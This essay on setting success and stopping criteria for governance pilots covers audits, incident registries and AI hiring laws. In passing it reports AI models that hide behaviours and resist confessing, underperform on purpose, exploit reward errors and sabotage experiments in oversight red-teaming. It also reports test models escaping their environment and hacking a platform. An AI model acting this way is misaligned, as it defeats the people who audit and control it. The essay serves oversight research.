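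Researchers can also set the thresholds too late. Two pilots published in 2026, *Tele-Group Cognitive Behavioural Family Intervention for Schizophrenia-Spectrum Disorders and Their Caregivers* and *Breathing Exercise for Chronic Pain Management in Breast Cancer Survivors*, have traffic-light criteria that their researchers drew up or applied after the results were in. Both teams say so openly, and the colours may be a useful summary, but they aren't a test. By contrast, the protocol for *CognIFied*, a Nigerian trial of cognitive training for young adults with psychosis, sets its thresholds in advance, with recruitment of 60 per cent in green and anything below 40 per cent in red.

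### Do red results stop trials?

Trials sometimes stop when they miss their progression criteria. Avery and colleagues describe COMMANDO, a trial of a portable scale meant to teach obese children to eat more slowly, which missed all its criteria and stopped. A Sheffield trial of "booster" sessions to keep people exercising also missed its criteria, including a target of 75 per cent of participants providing data after three months. It went ahead with changes, then closed early because too few people joined and too few supplied the main measurement.

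The Sheffield decision was the more typical. *A review of current practice* (Rosala-Hallas, Gamble and colleagues, 2019) examined 57 British trials with built-in pilots. Thirty-three met their criteria and continued, 14 missed them and continued anyway, and nine continued although it was unclear whether they had met theirs. One decision was on hold, and none of the trials had stopped. Five of the 14 went through a second review with new targets, a step that was not in any protocol. The sample included only trials still active or on their way to publication, so it may have missed some that were stopped because of a red result.

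Many methodologists tolerate this. Eldridge and colleagues say that in many pilots progression criteria are best treated as guidelines, partly because a small pilot can miss a threshold by chance. Mellor, Albury and colleagues (2023) agree in *Recommendations for progression criteria during external randomised pilot trial design*, and suggest that a red rating may simply mean a major problem needing urgent attention. They still want researchers to set criteria beforehand and justify them. *Progression from external pilot to definitive randomised controlled trial*, a review of published pilots, found that few justified their criteria.

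Guidelines make sense when the pilot prepares for a full trial. If the researchers judge the pilot too generously, the trial will still test the treatment, and the main loss is money and patients' time. A governance pilot often leads straight to adoption, with no later test that could reveal a mistaken approval, so the case for firm thresholds is stronger.

*Determining sample size for progression criteria for pragmatic pilot RCTs* (Lewis, Bromley and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter rule, in which the worst result decides and one red criterion is enough to stop the trial. This works only with a short list of criteria. If a sound trial has an 80 per cent chance of passing each of five independent criteria, its chance of passing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, the same as for the five-step chain.

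### Twenty systems

The ministry now plants one serious fault in each of 20 systems. It will call the result green if the checkers find at least 16 (80 per cent) and red if they find no more than 10 (50 per cent, the break-even rate). Anything from 11 to 15 is amber. If the checkers have the same chance of finding each fault, independently of the others, the binomial distribution gives the probability of each colour.

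| True detection rate | Red (0–10 found) | Amber (11–15) | Green (16–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 87% | 13% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 59% | 41% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 24% | 70% | 5% |
| 70% | 5% | 71% | 24% |
| 80% | 0.3% | 37% | 63% |
| 90% | under 0.1% | 4% | 96% |

The test makes it unlikely that a bad check will be adopted outright. A check that finds only half of the faults gets a green light less than 1 per cent of the time. But amber is by far the most likely result for any true detection rate between 60 and 70 per cent, and even a check that finds 80 per cent of faults fails to get a green light more than a third of the time. A check that finds 60 per cent gets a red light about one time in four, even though it would save the ministry an average of $40,000 per system on the original figures.

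Part of the trouble is that the sample is small. If the checkers find 12 of the 20 faults, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 36 to 81 per cent, so they could be losing the ministry a good deal of money or be as good as it hoped.

A larger test helps, but some checks will still land in amber. With 100 planted faults and the same percentage thresholds, a check with a true rate of 60 per cent would land in amber 97 per cent of the time, which is correct because its performance is middling. A check with a true rate of 80 per cent would still turn green only 56 per cent of the time, because its true rate is exactly at the threshold and chance will push its score below nearly as often as above. If the ministry wants a check of that quality to pass reliably, it has to set the green threshold below 80 per cent.

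Lewis and colleagues offer a way to choose the sample size. To distinguish an unacceptable rate of 50 per cent from a good one of 75 per cent, they recommend about 34 cases. A result of 17 or fewer successes is red, 26 or more is green, and anything in between is amber. If the true rate is 75 per cent, a pilot will reach green only about half the time, but it has a 90 per cent chance of scoring high enough to reject the 50 per cent rate in a standard statistical test. They split amber at that cut-off, about 22 of 34, with major amendments needed in the lower part and minor ones in the upper part.

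### What to do with amber

Amber is a common result, so the ministry needs a decision rule for it as much as for the other two. A rule such as "Officials will consider the findings in the round" is weak because it doesn't commit anyone to a particular action.

Wilson, Hudson and Brown (2024), in *Three-outcome designs for external pilot trials with progression criteria*, give three reasons for an amber zone between stop and go. It may protect against bad luck in a small sample, let researchers consider other evidence, or let them fix a problem and continue. In their example, a plain stop-or-go test needs about 52 patients to distinguish a rate of 50 per cent from one of 70 per cent with acceptable error rates. An amber zone could reduce this to 41, but only if the people deciding after an amber result are right 80 per cent of the time. If they are right only half the time, the error rates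 nearly double. An amber zone wide enough to include most middling results requires 98 patients.

An amber result is therefore useful only if the next step provides more information. The ministry could commit in advance to planting faults in 40 new systems, leaving the check unchanged, and then adopting it if the checkers find at least 26 and rejecting it otherwise. Over the whole procedure, the chance of adoption would be about 2 per cent for a check with a true detection rate of 50 per cent, 27 per cent at 60, 81 per cent at 70 and over 99 per cent at 80. This is much more decisive than the first test alone, and the ministry pays for the extra systems only when it needs them. The procedure would still usually reject a check with a true rate of 60 per cent, but that may be acceptable because the small saving from such a check would disappear if agencies left some faults unrepaired.

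The ministry might instead revise the check after an amber result. Like the rewritten procurement form, the revised check would need a test on new cases. Wilson and colleagues recommend a second pilot when researchers make a change they had not anticipated. Allowing for improvement within a single pilot requires a much larger sample. In their example, a known gain of 12.5 percentage points from the adjustment raises the required sample from 52 to 275.

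A deadline helps too. Avery and colleagues cite TARVA, a trial comparing two operations for arthritic ankles. If the trial had not reached 10 per cent of its recruitment target after six months, the team had to send the funder a plan for improvement. If recruitment was still behind target after 15 months, they would consider halting the trial. This did not commit them to halting it, but the deadlines meant the trial could not stay in amber unnoticed.

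### Stopping early

Each of the 20 checks costs $200,000, so the ministry may not want to finish a test that is going badly. Red is certain once the checkers have missed ten faults, and green is certain once they have found 16. The ministry can stop at either point without changing the result.

Stopping any sooner requires a forecast of the final result. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) explains the usual tool, conditional power. This is the probability that a trial will end in a statistically significant result, given the data so far and an assumption about the data to come. Researchers typically call a trial futile when that probability falls below a limit set between 10 and 20 per cent.

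Whether a pilot stops early can depend on the success rate assumed for the remaining cases. Suppose the checkers have found seven of the first ten faults, so they need nine of the last ten to reach green. Their chance of doing so is 38 per cent if their true rate is the 80 per cent that the ministry hoped for, but 15 per cent if it is the 70 per cent seen so far. With a limit of 20 per cent, the pilot would continue under the first assumption and stop under the second. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* similarly found that, among 52 trials that had ended for futility, stopping was probably reasonable in many if the trend up to then was accurate, but often not by the usual limits if the original expectations still held. The ministry should therefore write down the assumption as well as the limit. It should also say whether stopping means abandoning the check or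 treating the result as amber, because a team that can no longer reach 16 may still end up with 14.

In medicine these rules usually leave room for judgement. The SHINE trial, which tested intensive control of blood sugar after a stroke, planned four interim analyses and stopped for futility at the fourth, after enrolling 1,151 of an intended 1,400 patients. Its futility rule was non-binding, so the trial could have continued if other information had supported doing so. Ciolino and colleagues think non-binding rules are generally right, provided that the plan is in place beforehand and an impartial board reviews the results. However, Tyson, Pedroza and colleagues (2016) complain in *Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial* that trial protocols often leave their stopping guidelines vague or omit them.

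Stopping early to declare success is riskier than stopping early for failure, because every extra look at the data is another chance to get a good result by luck. Suppose that the ministry adopts the check as soon as the running score reaches 80 per cent, starting with the fifth system. A check that finds only half of the faults in the long run has a 19 per cent chance of finding at least four of the first five, but a 0.6 per cent chance of finding at least 16 of 20. Clinical trials guard against this by requiring stronger evidence at the early looks. A Brazilian trial of a procedure to remove clots from stroke patients required a p-value below 0.0125 at its first look, half of the conventional one-sided limit of 0.025. The result was 0.004, and the trial stopped with 174 of the 690 planned patients fully followed up.

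### No effect found

A pilot that finds no effect has not necessarily shown that there is none. *Clinical trials with interim analyses* notes that a finding of futility may reflect a badly designed trial rather than an ineffective treatment. In SHINE, 20.5 per cent of patients under intensive control had a good outcome, compared with 21.6 per cent under standard control. If the two groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on that difference is nearly 5 percentage points either way. The data therefore make a large benefit very unlikely but are compatible with a benefit of 2 or 3 points.

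Seeing no failures is just as easy to misread. Suppose the ministry stops using planted faults, has 20 ordinary systems checked, and sees no serious fault in any of them over the following year. If 5 per cent of systems had such faults and the check did nothing, there would still be a 36 per cent chance of seeing none in the 20. The result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14 per cent, at which all 20 systems would still be clean roughly 5 per cent of the time (0.86²⁰).

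To show that a mechanism has no worthwhile effect, its evaluators have to specify the smallest worthwhile effect and then collect enough data to rule it out. The procurement office from the earlier example wanted at least 20 fewer overlooked problems per 100 purchases. Suppose it found 30 without the form and 27 with it. The difference of 3 has a margin of error of about 12 or 13 either way, so the office could rule out a reduction of 20 and would be right to withdraw the form for missing its target. But it could not rule out a reduction of 10, so it would be wrong to announce that impact-assessment forms don't work.

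## What would count as success for a pilot of AI audits?

A pilot that only counts findings cannot show whether a low count means that few systems have serious problems or that auditors miss most of them. The expected number of findings is the number of systems, times the share with problems, times the share of those problems that auditors catch. If auditors examine 20 AI systems, they would be expected to report one serious problem if one system in 20 has such a problem and they catch every one, but also if half of the systems have one and they catch a tenth of them. The developer can credit its engineers for the low count and a critic can blame the auditors, and the count alone cannot settle their disagreement.

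A high count of confirmed findings is easier to interpret than a low one, because auditors who miss nearly everything can't produce many true findings. But safe systems would give auditors little to find, so anyone who hopes the systems are safe should plan for a low count.

### Oral exams for AI researchers

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes auditing people instead of systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues worry that the staff who approve this code no longer understand it. In the open-source AI projects they studied, human reviewers' comments per line of code fell by more than half between early 2024 and mid-2026.

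In a comprehension audit, outside auditors pick a piece of a lab's research, such as a change to how it trains its models, and question the people responsible at short notice, for example for up to 90 minutes. The staff may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or to answer questions. As a group, they must be able to explain in depth how they designed the work, how the code behaves and why they made their choices. They must also know the results well. They don't have to explain why the model itself behaves as it does, because the whole industry struggles with that.

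The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the lab has to pause any release that depends on the work until the team has closed the gap in its understanding. After repeated failures, the whole unit can lose its authority to release anything.

The method has no track record, so Bodkin and colleagues want a pilot at a leading lab. Over three months, two outside auditors would spend about two weeks learning how the lab works and then conduct about two audits a week. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that this would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 of the lab's, not counting the work of bringing the auditors in and giving them access. During the pilot, the lab would agree only to review and respond to the problems the auditors reported, and would not have to pause anything.

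Bodkin and colleagues would register these outcomes before the pilot began:

| Outcome | Threshold for success |
|---|---|
| Two auditors, grading separately, give the same rating on each topic | At least 90% of the time |
| They agree on whether a topic has any minor gaps | At least 90% of the time |
| Preparation fits the time allowed | 90% of the time |
| The lab and auditors manage to schedule the meeting within the agreed period | At least 90% of the time |
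| How often the auditors find minor gaps or give a conditional grade on a topic | None |
| Whether automated signals, such as how long staff spend reading AI output, predict poor understanding | None |
| What participants think of the audits and whether they changed their habits | None |

This is much firmer than the insurance regulators' plan, which had no thresholds. Bodkin and colleagues also explain the size of their pilot. They assume that 10 per cent of audits would end in failure and want a 90 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. The chance is 89.1 per cent with 21 audits (1 − 0.9²¹) and 90.2 per cent with 22, so they need at least 22.

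Even if all 22 teams passed, the lab could not conclude that its staff nearly always understand their work. With a true failure rate of 12.7 per cent, all 22 teams would still pass 5 per cent of the time (0.873²²), so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 13 per cent, or roughly one team in eight.

Even that bound applies to the share of teams that don't understand their work only if the auditors always recognise ignorance. Otherwise it limits only the share of audits that would end in failure, which can be much lower. Suppose the auditors notice half of the teams that lack understanding. If a tenth of teams lack it, the chance of seeing a failure in 22 audits drops from 90 to 68 per cent. A run of 22 passes is then compatible with about a quarter of teams not understanding their work. If the auditors never notice ignorance, 22 passes are compatible with any level of it.

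### Auditors who notice nothing

Two auditors who pass everybody on every topic and never record a gap would meet all four numerical thresholds. Their ratings would agree 100 per cent of the time, they would need little preparation, and they would easily keep to the timetable.

Two auditors could agree on most topics without assessing any of them. If each gives a full pass on 95 per cent of topics and a conditional pass on the rest, choosing at random, they will agree about 90.5 per cent of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). A measure such as Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, and would be about zero for these two auditors. Whoever runs the pilot should register a threshold for kappa, or for agreement on the topics where at least one auditor saw a gap.

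Bodkin and colleagues concede that if the auditors find no gaps, the pilot could not show whether the staff understand their work or the audit fails to detect ignorance. They argue that it would still establish whether the audits are reliable and feasible and what they cost. That is a reasonable aim for an exploratory pilot, because if two experts can't grade the same conversation alike, there is little point in asking whether the grades are right. But Bodkin and colleagues also want a successful pilot to lead to wider use and eventually to a legal requirement. On these criteria, a lab's pilot could count as a success without any evidence that the audits detect gaps in staff's understanding.

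The pilot also has no stopping criterion. Bodkin and colleagues describe in detail what should happen to a team that fails its audit, but they don't specify what the organisers should do if the pilot fails. If the auditors agreed on 75 per cent of ratings, the organisers could revise the grading guide, hire better auditors or give up, and any of these would fit the plan. The organisers could fix this by adding a sentence that commits them to make one revision, run a second round of audits, and end the scheme if agreement is still below a stated figure.

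Removing the penalty from the pilot makes it easier to find a willing lab, but it weakens the test. Staff have more reason to cram the night before, postpone the meeting or argue with the result when a product's release depends on the grade. A lab that holds 90 per cent of its meetings on time when nothing is at stake may do worse when a poor grade can delay a product. Applying the real penalty to a few low-priority projects would give some idea of how much it changes behaviour.

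### Planting ignorance

Planted faults would resolve the main ambiguity, but it is not obvious how to plant a gap in someone's understanding. One way would be for the lab to recruit 20 small teams and have each direct AI agents through a minor but real piece of research. Ten of the teams read and discuss everything the agents produce, and ten approve it unread. All 20 then go through the normal audit, with the usual short notice and chance to cram, and the auditors don't know which teams read the work.

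The organisers could call the pilot a success if the auditors failed at least nine of the ten projects whose teams had not done the reading, and end the scheme if they failed five or fewer. Auditors who catch half of such cases on average would have about a 1 per cent chance of failing nine or more, while those who catch 90 per cent would have a 74 per cent chance. Including ten teams that did the reading would show whether the auditors fail everyone. At two audits a week, the exercise would add ten weeks to the pilot, a real burden but a small one compared with a legal requirement that might follow.

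The planted cases would also make the ordinary audits more informative. If the auditors caught all ten, the 95 per cent lower bound on their detection rate would be 74 per cent. Combined with the earlier bound of 12.7 per cent, this would let them conclude from 22 clean audits that at most about 17 per cent of the lab's teams lacked understanding. This assumes that real ignorance is as easy to spot as the planted kind, which may not be true. A team that skims its AI's output for a year may become much better at sounding informed than a team that skipped the reading once.

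### Language models with planted secrets

Researchers who audit models instead of people have taken this kind of test further. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues tested 56 models with hidden behaviours. The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned a model at some length and then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. Another AI system counted the audit as successful if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model with each set of tools.

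The agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time using only ordinary conversation with the target. The best additional tool raised this to 58 per cent by using a helper model to write many different openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. Tools for inspecting the target's internal workings generally helped less, and one of them, meant to make the target more honest, lowered success to 22.3 per cent. With this tool, targets often claimed to have faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads.

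Some tools also made one problem easier to find but another harder. When the agent could read summaries of earlier automated tests, it succeeded in 41 of 64 attempts to identify models that defer to users who are wrong, compared with 17 without the summaries. But it succeeded in only 37 of 64 attempts to identify models that withhold information to protect animals, compared with 60 without them. Organisers who counted only the new discoveries would have recommended the summaries, although the overall success rate fell to 30.9 per cent. This is a good reason to give any audit pilot a comparison group that works without the new tool.

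The agent succeeded far more often on models that had learned their behaviour from documents than on models that had learned it from demonstrations, and stronger training against confession widened the gap. Across the tools, it succeeded in 51.3 per cent of attempts on document-trained models that had undergone a mild form of this training. The rate was 22.2 per cent on demonstration-trained models that had undergone training that explicitly penalised confession, and no tool beat ordinary conversation on those models by more than 2.1 percentage points. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the same audit method would narrowly pass on the first group and fail by a wide margin on the second.

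Human auditors have played similar games. Sheshadri and colleagues mention one from 2025 in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective of exploiting errors in how its training rewarded it. In another, auditors who could only talk to the models could not identify those that were deliberately underperforming. Such games are hard to repeat because the teams can't play again once they know the answer.

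None of these figures predicts what a real auditor would miss. The agent ran on a small model that is now dated, so an agent using a current model would probably find more. But behaviours that researchers add through brief extra training may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually during a model's main training. Every AuditBench model had a hidden behaviour and the agent had ten guesses, so the success rates don't reflect false alarms, and a regulator could not tolerate nine wrong accusations for every right one. The researchers also refined their tools on 12 of the models and appear to have included those 12 in the overall rates, which would slightly inflate the tools' results.

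The results are even less relevant to comprehension audits, because an AI agent's skill at exposing a model's secrets may have no bearing on whether a person can expose a bluffing engineer. Only the method of testing auditors on planted cases of varying difficulty carries over.

A pilot should also test whether the written reports use their evidence properly. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, had a small language model write audit reports on 60 passages of AI policy, citing the evidence supplied with each. In one version of the experiment, part of that evidence was irrelevant because it came from the inner workings of another model as it processed a different passage. Reviewers judged 39 of the 60 reports largely correct about the policy but found that they seriously misused the evidence. Only three of those 39 contained any warning that the evidence was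 weak. The model could reach the right conclusions by reading the passage, so checking the conclusions alone would not have revealed the misuse. The experiment used only one small model to write the reports, and a better one might do better. Still, an audit pilot could easily include a few files of evidence from the wrong case and count how often the auditors object.

### New York's hiring law

New York City made one kind of AI audit mandatory without testing it in this way. *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (City of New York, 2021) bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

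The auditor calculates an impact ratio, the rate at which the tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. In the city's worked example, a tool selects 48 per cent of men and 47 per cent of women, so the ratio for women is 0.979. American employment lawyers commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The city council passed the law in November 2021 and enforcement began in July 2023. The law also has no criterion for its own success, no required trial run or evaluation, and no expiry date.

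For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators at Cornell University searched for employers' audits and notices to candidates as a determined job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit (about 5 per cent) and 13 had posted a notice (about 3 per cent). The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

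The researchers explain why nobody can tell whether the 95 per cent of employers for which they found no audit were breaking the law. Some may not use such tools. Others may use them and decide that the law doesn't apply, because the city's rules cover a score only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore run identical software and have different duties. The researchers call the result "null compliance", meaning that the lack of an audit is not evidence of a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

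The audits that employers did post are just as ambiguous. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, which could mean that the tools are fair or that employers hide bad results. Some evidence supports the second explanation. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit with two low ratios before the students began their search. Employers also have a financial reason to hide low ratios. The researchers put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a low ratio on a public website could help the plaintiff in a much more expensive discrimination case.

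By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had gathered all 44 public audit reports they knew of, which covered 116 audits. It is impossible to judge whether 44 is a good number without knowing how many employers should have posted a report.

The New York state comptroller, who audits public bodies, then examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller's staff made test calls about automated hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. They also checked the posted audits of 32 companies that the department had already reviewed, and found at least 17 potential problems where the department had found one.

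Until then, finding one problem in 32 reviews could have been taken as a sign of good compliance. The second reading showed that the department had missed most of the problems. If each of the 17 problems was at a different company, the department and the comptroller disagreed about roughly half of the 32, far more than Bodkin and colleagues' threshold would allow. A test of agreement is more likely to expose such blind spots when the two auditors are independent than when they have trained together.

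### Criteria the city could have set

The city could have run a six-month trial before making the law binding and published criteria like those below. The thresholds are illustrative.

| What the trial would check | Result that would send the law back for redesign | What later studies found |
|---|---|---|
| Do complaints reach the department? | Fewer than 90% of test calls arrive | 25% arrived |
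| Do the department's reviewers notice problems? | They find fewer than half as many as a second team does in the same audits | 1 against at least 17 |
| Do employers with a covered tool post an audit? | Fewer than 80% do so, or the city cannot count the employers concerned | Nobody could count them |
| Do posted audits resemble unposted ones? | Low ratios are much more common in audits that employers submit confidentially | Nobody has collected unposted audits to compare |

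The comptroller's figures would have triggered a redesign under each of the first three rows. The third applies because it counts an unknown total as a failure. That clause matters most, because without it officials could have reported 18 audits as an encouraging start and left finding the total to later research.

The first three criteria could have been chosen without knowing how the law would fail, because they follow directly from how it is supposed to work. Employers have to post audits, candidates have to be able to complain, and the department has to recognise a bad audit. The test calls needed only a telephone. Counting the employers would have been harder, because someone would have had to examine the hiring software of a random sample of companies and decide which tools the law covers. If that had proved impossible, the city would have learned before July 2023 that its definition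 was unworkable.

The law may still have done some good. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York, and the researchers think the law is most likely to help by making companies consider whether they need such tools at all. But using fewer automated tools may not reduce discrimination, since the human recruiters who replace them may be more biased. The researchers conclude that nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination in hiring.

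Enforcement has since become more serious. The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with a larger budget, more staff and a research division, whose early priorities include algorithmic decision-making. Better reviewers could find more of the problems in posted audits, but they would have a harder time with employers that post nothing, as long as those employers can decide for themselves whether the law applies. *Null Compliance* recommends defining the covered tools by what they do, regardless of how an employer claims to use them, and collecting the audits in one public place. Both changes would make missing audits easier to count.

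### Evaluators inside the labs

According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI committed in 2026 to bring in independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic wants governments to require this of other developers. Such evaluators could see far more than a job seeker looking at an employer's website. But if they spent six months in a lab and reported nothing alarming, outsiders would again have to guess whether the lab was careful or the evaluators had missed something.

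Bodkin and colleagues report no criteria by which either company will judge these arrangements, so it is unclear whether any exist. They do identify a similar gap in how the companies report the share of their research that AI now does. Both companies publish measurements of this, but neither has proposed a level at which it would limit anything.

To learn whether the evaluators can use their access, a lab would need to plant problems for them to find. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and others for "oversight red-teaming", in which a lab directs an AI system to subvert the lab's research, for instance by trying to sabotage experiments, and checks whether its oversight systems notice. The same exercise could test the evaluators. Over their first six months, the lab might plant ten incidents, such as a sabotaged experiment or a safety result missing from an internal report.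 The lab and the evaluators would agree beforehand on how many the evaluators must find for the arrangement to continue, and on what the lab will change if they find fewer.

The lab would have to know about the incidents to keep them harmless, but another evaluator or a government institute should choose them and afterwards publish the list, along with how many the audit found.

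## What would count as success for incident registries and compute reporting?

An incident registry contains only the incidents people report, and a compute register contains only the models their makers declare. A pilot of either needs to estimate completeness, the share of reportable incidents or models that people report. Without this estimate, a short list is as ambiguous as an audit with no findings, because it may mean that there was little to report or that companies underreported.

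### Why a count of incidents cannot fail

If an incident registry is judged only by the number of reports it receives, no result can end the scheme, because its organisers can present either a rise or a fall as success. Suppose a registry receives 40 reports in its first year and 80 in its second. AI systems may have done twice as much harm. Or there may have been 200 incidents in both years, with companies reporting 20 per cent of them at first and 40 per cent later. The registry may also have widened its definition to include near misses. Whatever the cause, the organisers could cite the rise as proof that they are catching more incidents. If reports had fallen to 20, they could have credited the registry with making AI safer.

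Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes how much people use AI, how often a use causes harm and how likely anyone is to record that harm:

reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

They tried to separate these for chatbots that encourage, or fail to discourage, users with thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from the news, had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. A similar monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had 8 and 77, but only 1 and 3 after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles. When they counted the harms described in the AI Incident Database's entries instead of the entries, the total rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Two entries that described problems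 across whole platforms accounted for nearly all the increase.

Using OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT and data on how many people use chatbots, the researchers then estimated that conversations with a bad response had risen from about 2.4 million to 4 million. All conversations on the subject had tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a bad response had fallen from 60 to 33 per cent. These figures are rough, because they assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. In the researchers' own model, the conclusion that use had grown while each conversation had become safer received a weight of only 59 per cent. If that conclusion is right, a registry could record more harm every year while the product improves.

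### Two overlapping lists

Evaluators can estimate how many incidents the registry missed by comparing it with a second list. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many fish in the next catch are marked.

Suppose that a registry holds 40 incidents, a press-based database holds 60, and 12 appear in both. The registry has caught 12 of the 60 incidents that journalists found, or 20 per cent. If those 60 are a fair sample of all incidents, the registry has also caught about 20 per cent of the total, which must then be about 200. In general, with n₁ incidents on one list, n₂ on the other and m on both, the estimated total is:

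N = n₁n₂ / m = (40 × 60) / 12 = 200

Unlike a count, this estimate can show that the registry is failing. The organisers could announce that they will keep the registry unchanged if it contains at least 36 of the first 60 incidents reported in the press, and redesign it if it contains 15 or fewer. They need a fair number of cases for the estimate to be precise, though. If the registry contains 12 of the 60, the 95 per cent confidence interval for completeness runs from about 11 to 32 per cent, so the total number of incidents could be from about 125 to 370.

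How complete a registry needs to be depends on its purpose. If one fault causes ten separate incidents and companies report each with a probability of 20 per cent, the registry has an 89 per cent chance of receiving at least one report of the fault (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the fault causes only two incidents, the chance is 36 per cent. A registry meant to warn of common faults can therefore be useful even if companies report few incidents, but one meant to detect rare disasters needs them to report nearly all.

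The formula assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that an incident in the press is no more or less likely than any other to be in the registry. This is often false, because a dramatic incident attracts journalists and is also hard for a company to hide. Suppose there are really 400 incidents, 50 dramatic and 350 obscure:

| | Incidents | In the registry | In the press | Expected in both |
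|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic | 50 | 20 | 25 | 10 |
| Obscure | 350 | 20 | 35 | 2 |
| All | 400 | 40 | 60 | 12 |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula still gives 200 incidents and a completeness of 20 per cent, but the true completeness is 10 per cent. When the same incidents tend to appear on both lists, the formula overstates the registry's completeness. Applying it to each row separately would give the right answer, but an overlap of two is too small to rely on.

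The bias can also go the other way. If companies see no point in reporting incidents that newspapers have already covered, the overlap shrinks and the registry looks less complete than it is. Poor matching has the same effect. If the organisers fail to match 3 of the 12 shared incidents, perhaps because the reports leave out names, they will estimate 267 incidents and a completeness of 15 per cent.

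Two press-based databases would make a poor pair of lists for estimating the total number of incidents. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, drew on the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and a third repository. All three rely mostly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reports, so a story that reaches one is likely to reach the others. Harms that build up slowly, such as a child's growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a reportable event. The estimated total omits incidents that had no chance of appearing on either list.

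Complaints to customer support, insurance claims or confidential staff surveys would probably make better second lists. Companies could try the method on their own records first, since they cannot report what they have not noticed. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents.

### What the reports achieve

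A complete registry can still be useless if nobody acts on it, so a pilot should also track what happens to each report. The most direct indicator is the share of reports that lead to a repair or a warning to other companies. Organisers could raise this share by discouraging minor reports, so they should publish it next to the estimate of completeness.

Time to report matters because a warning is less useful after other companies have made the same mistake. Deadlines usually run from the day a developer discovers an incident, which rewards developers for discovering it late. Measuring from the day the incident began is better. The European Commission's reporting template includes the incident's start and detection dates but, as Sidhu and colleagues note, doesn't formally define them.

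Counting repeat incidents comes closest to measuring whether anyone has learned from earlier ones. The organisers could list the faults the registry has warned about, then count how often each one causes harm elsewhere in the following year. They would have to decide beforehand whether one faulty model that harms people at 30 companies counts as one incident or 30, and they would have to adjust the count for growth in AI use.

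Cost per report is easy to calculate, but a registry can lower it by collecting cheap reports that achieve nothing. A registry that costs $2 million a year and receives 40 reports spends $50,000 per report. If only eight lead to a repair or a warning, it spends $250,000 for each of those, and their average benefit must be at least that much for the registry to break even.

### California's definition

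California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. None of these incidents triggered SB 53, California's AI safety law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold. SB 53 counts a loss of control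 over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury.

A registry that recorded every incident meeting the law's definition would therefore have contained none of these breakouts, so the definition needs its own test. Before the law took effect, the state could have asked a panel to choose 20 real or plausible incidents that officials would want to know about, then checked how many the draft definition covered. If it covered fewer than, say, 15, the drafters would have had to revise it.

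OpenAI has asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The broader definition would raise the number of reports even if AI became no more dangerous, so the state would need to keep a separate count under the old definition to compare one year with the next.

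The first annual report on these incidents is due on 1 January 2027. CalMatters (2025) warned that the report would not identify the models involved because it will be anonymised. The underlying reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot match them against press coverage, but the Office of Emergency Services can. Without revealing any company's secrets, it could publish how many incidents were reported to it, how many qualifying incidents appeared in the press, and how many appeared in both.

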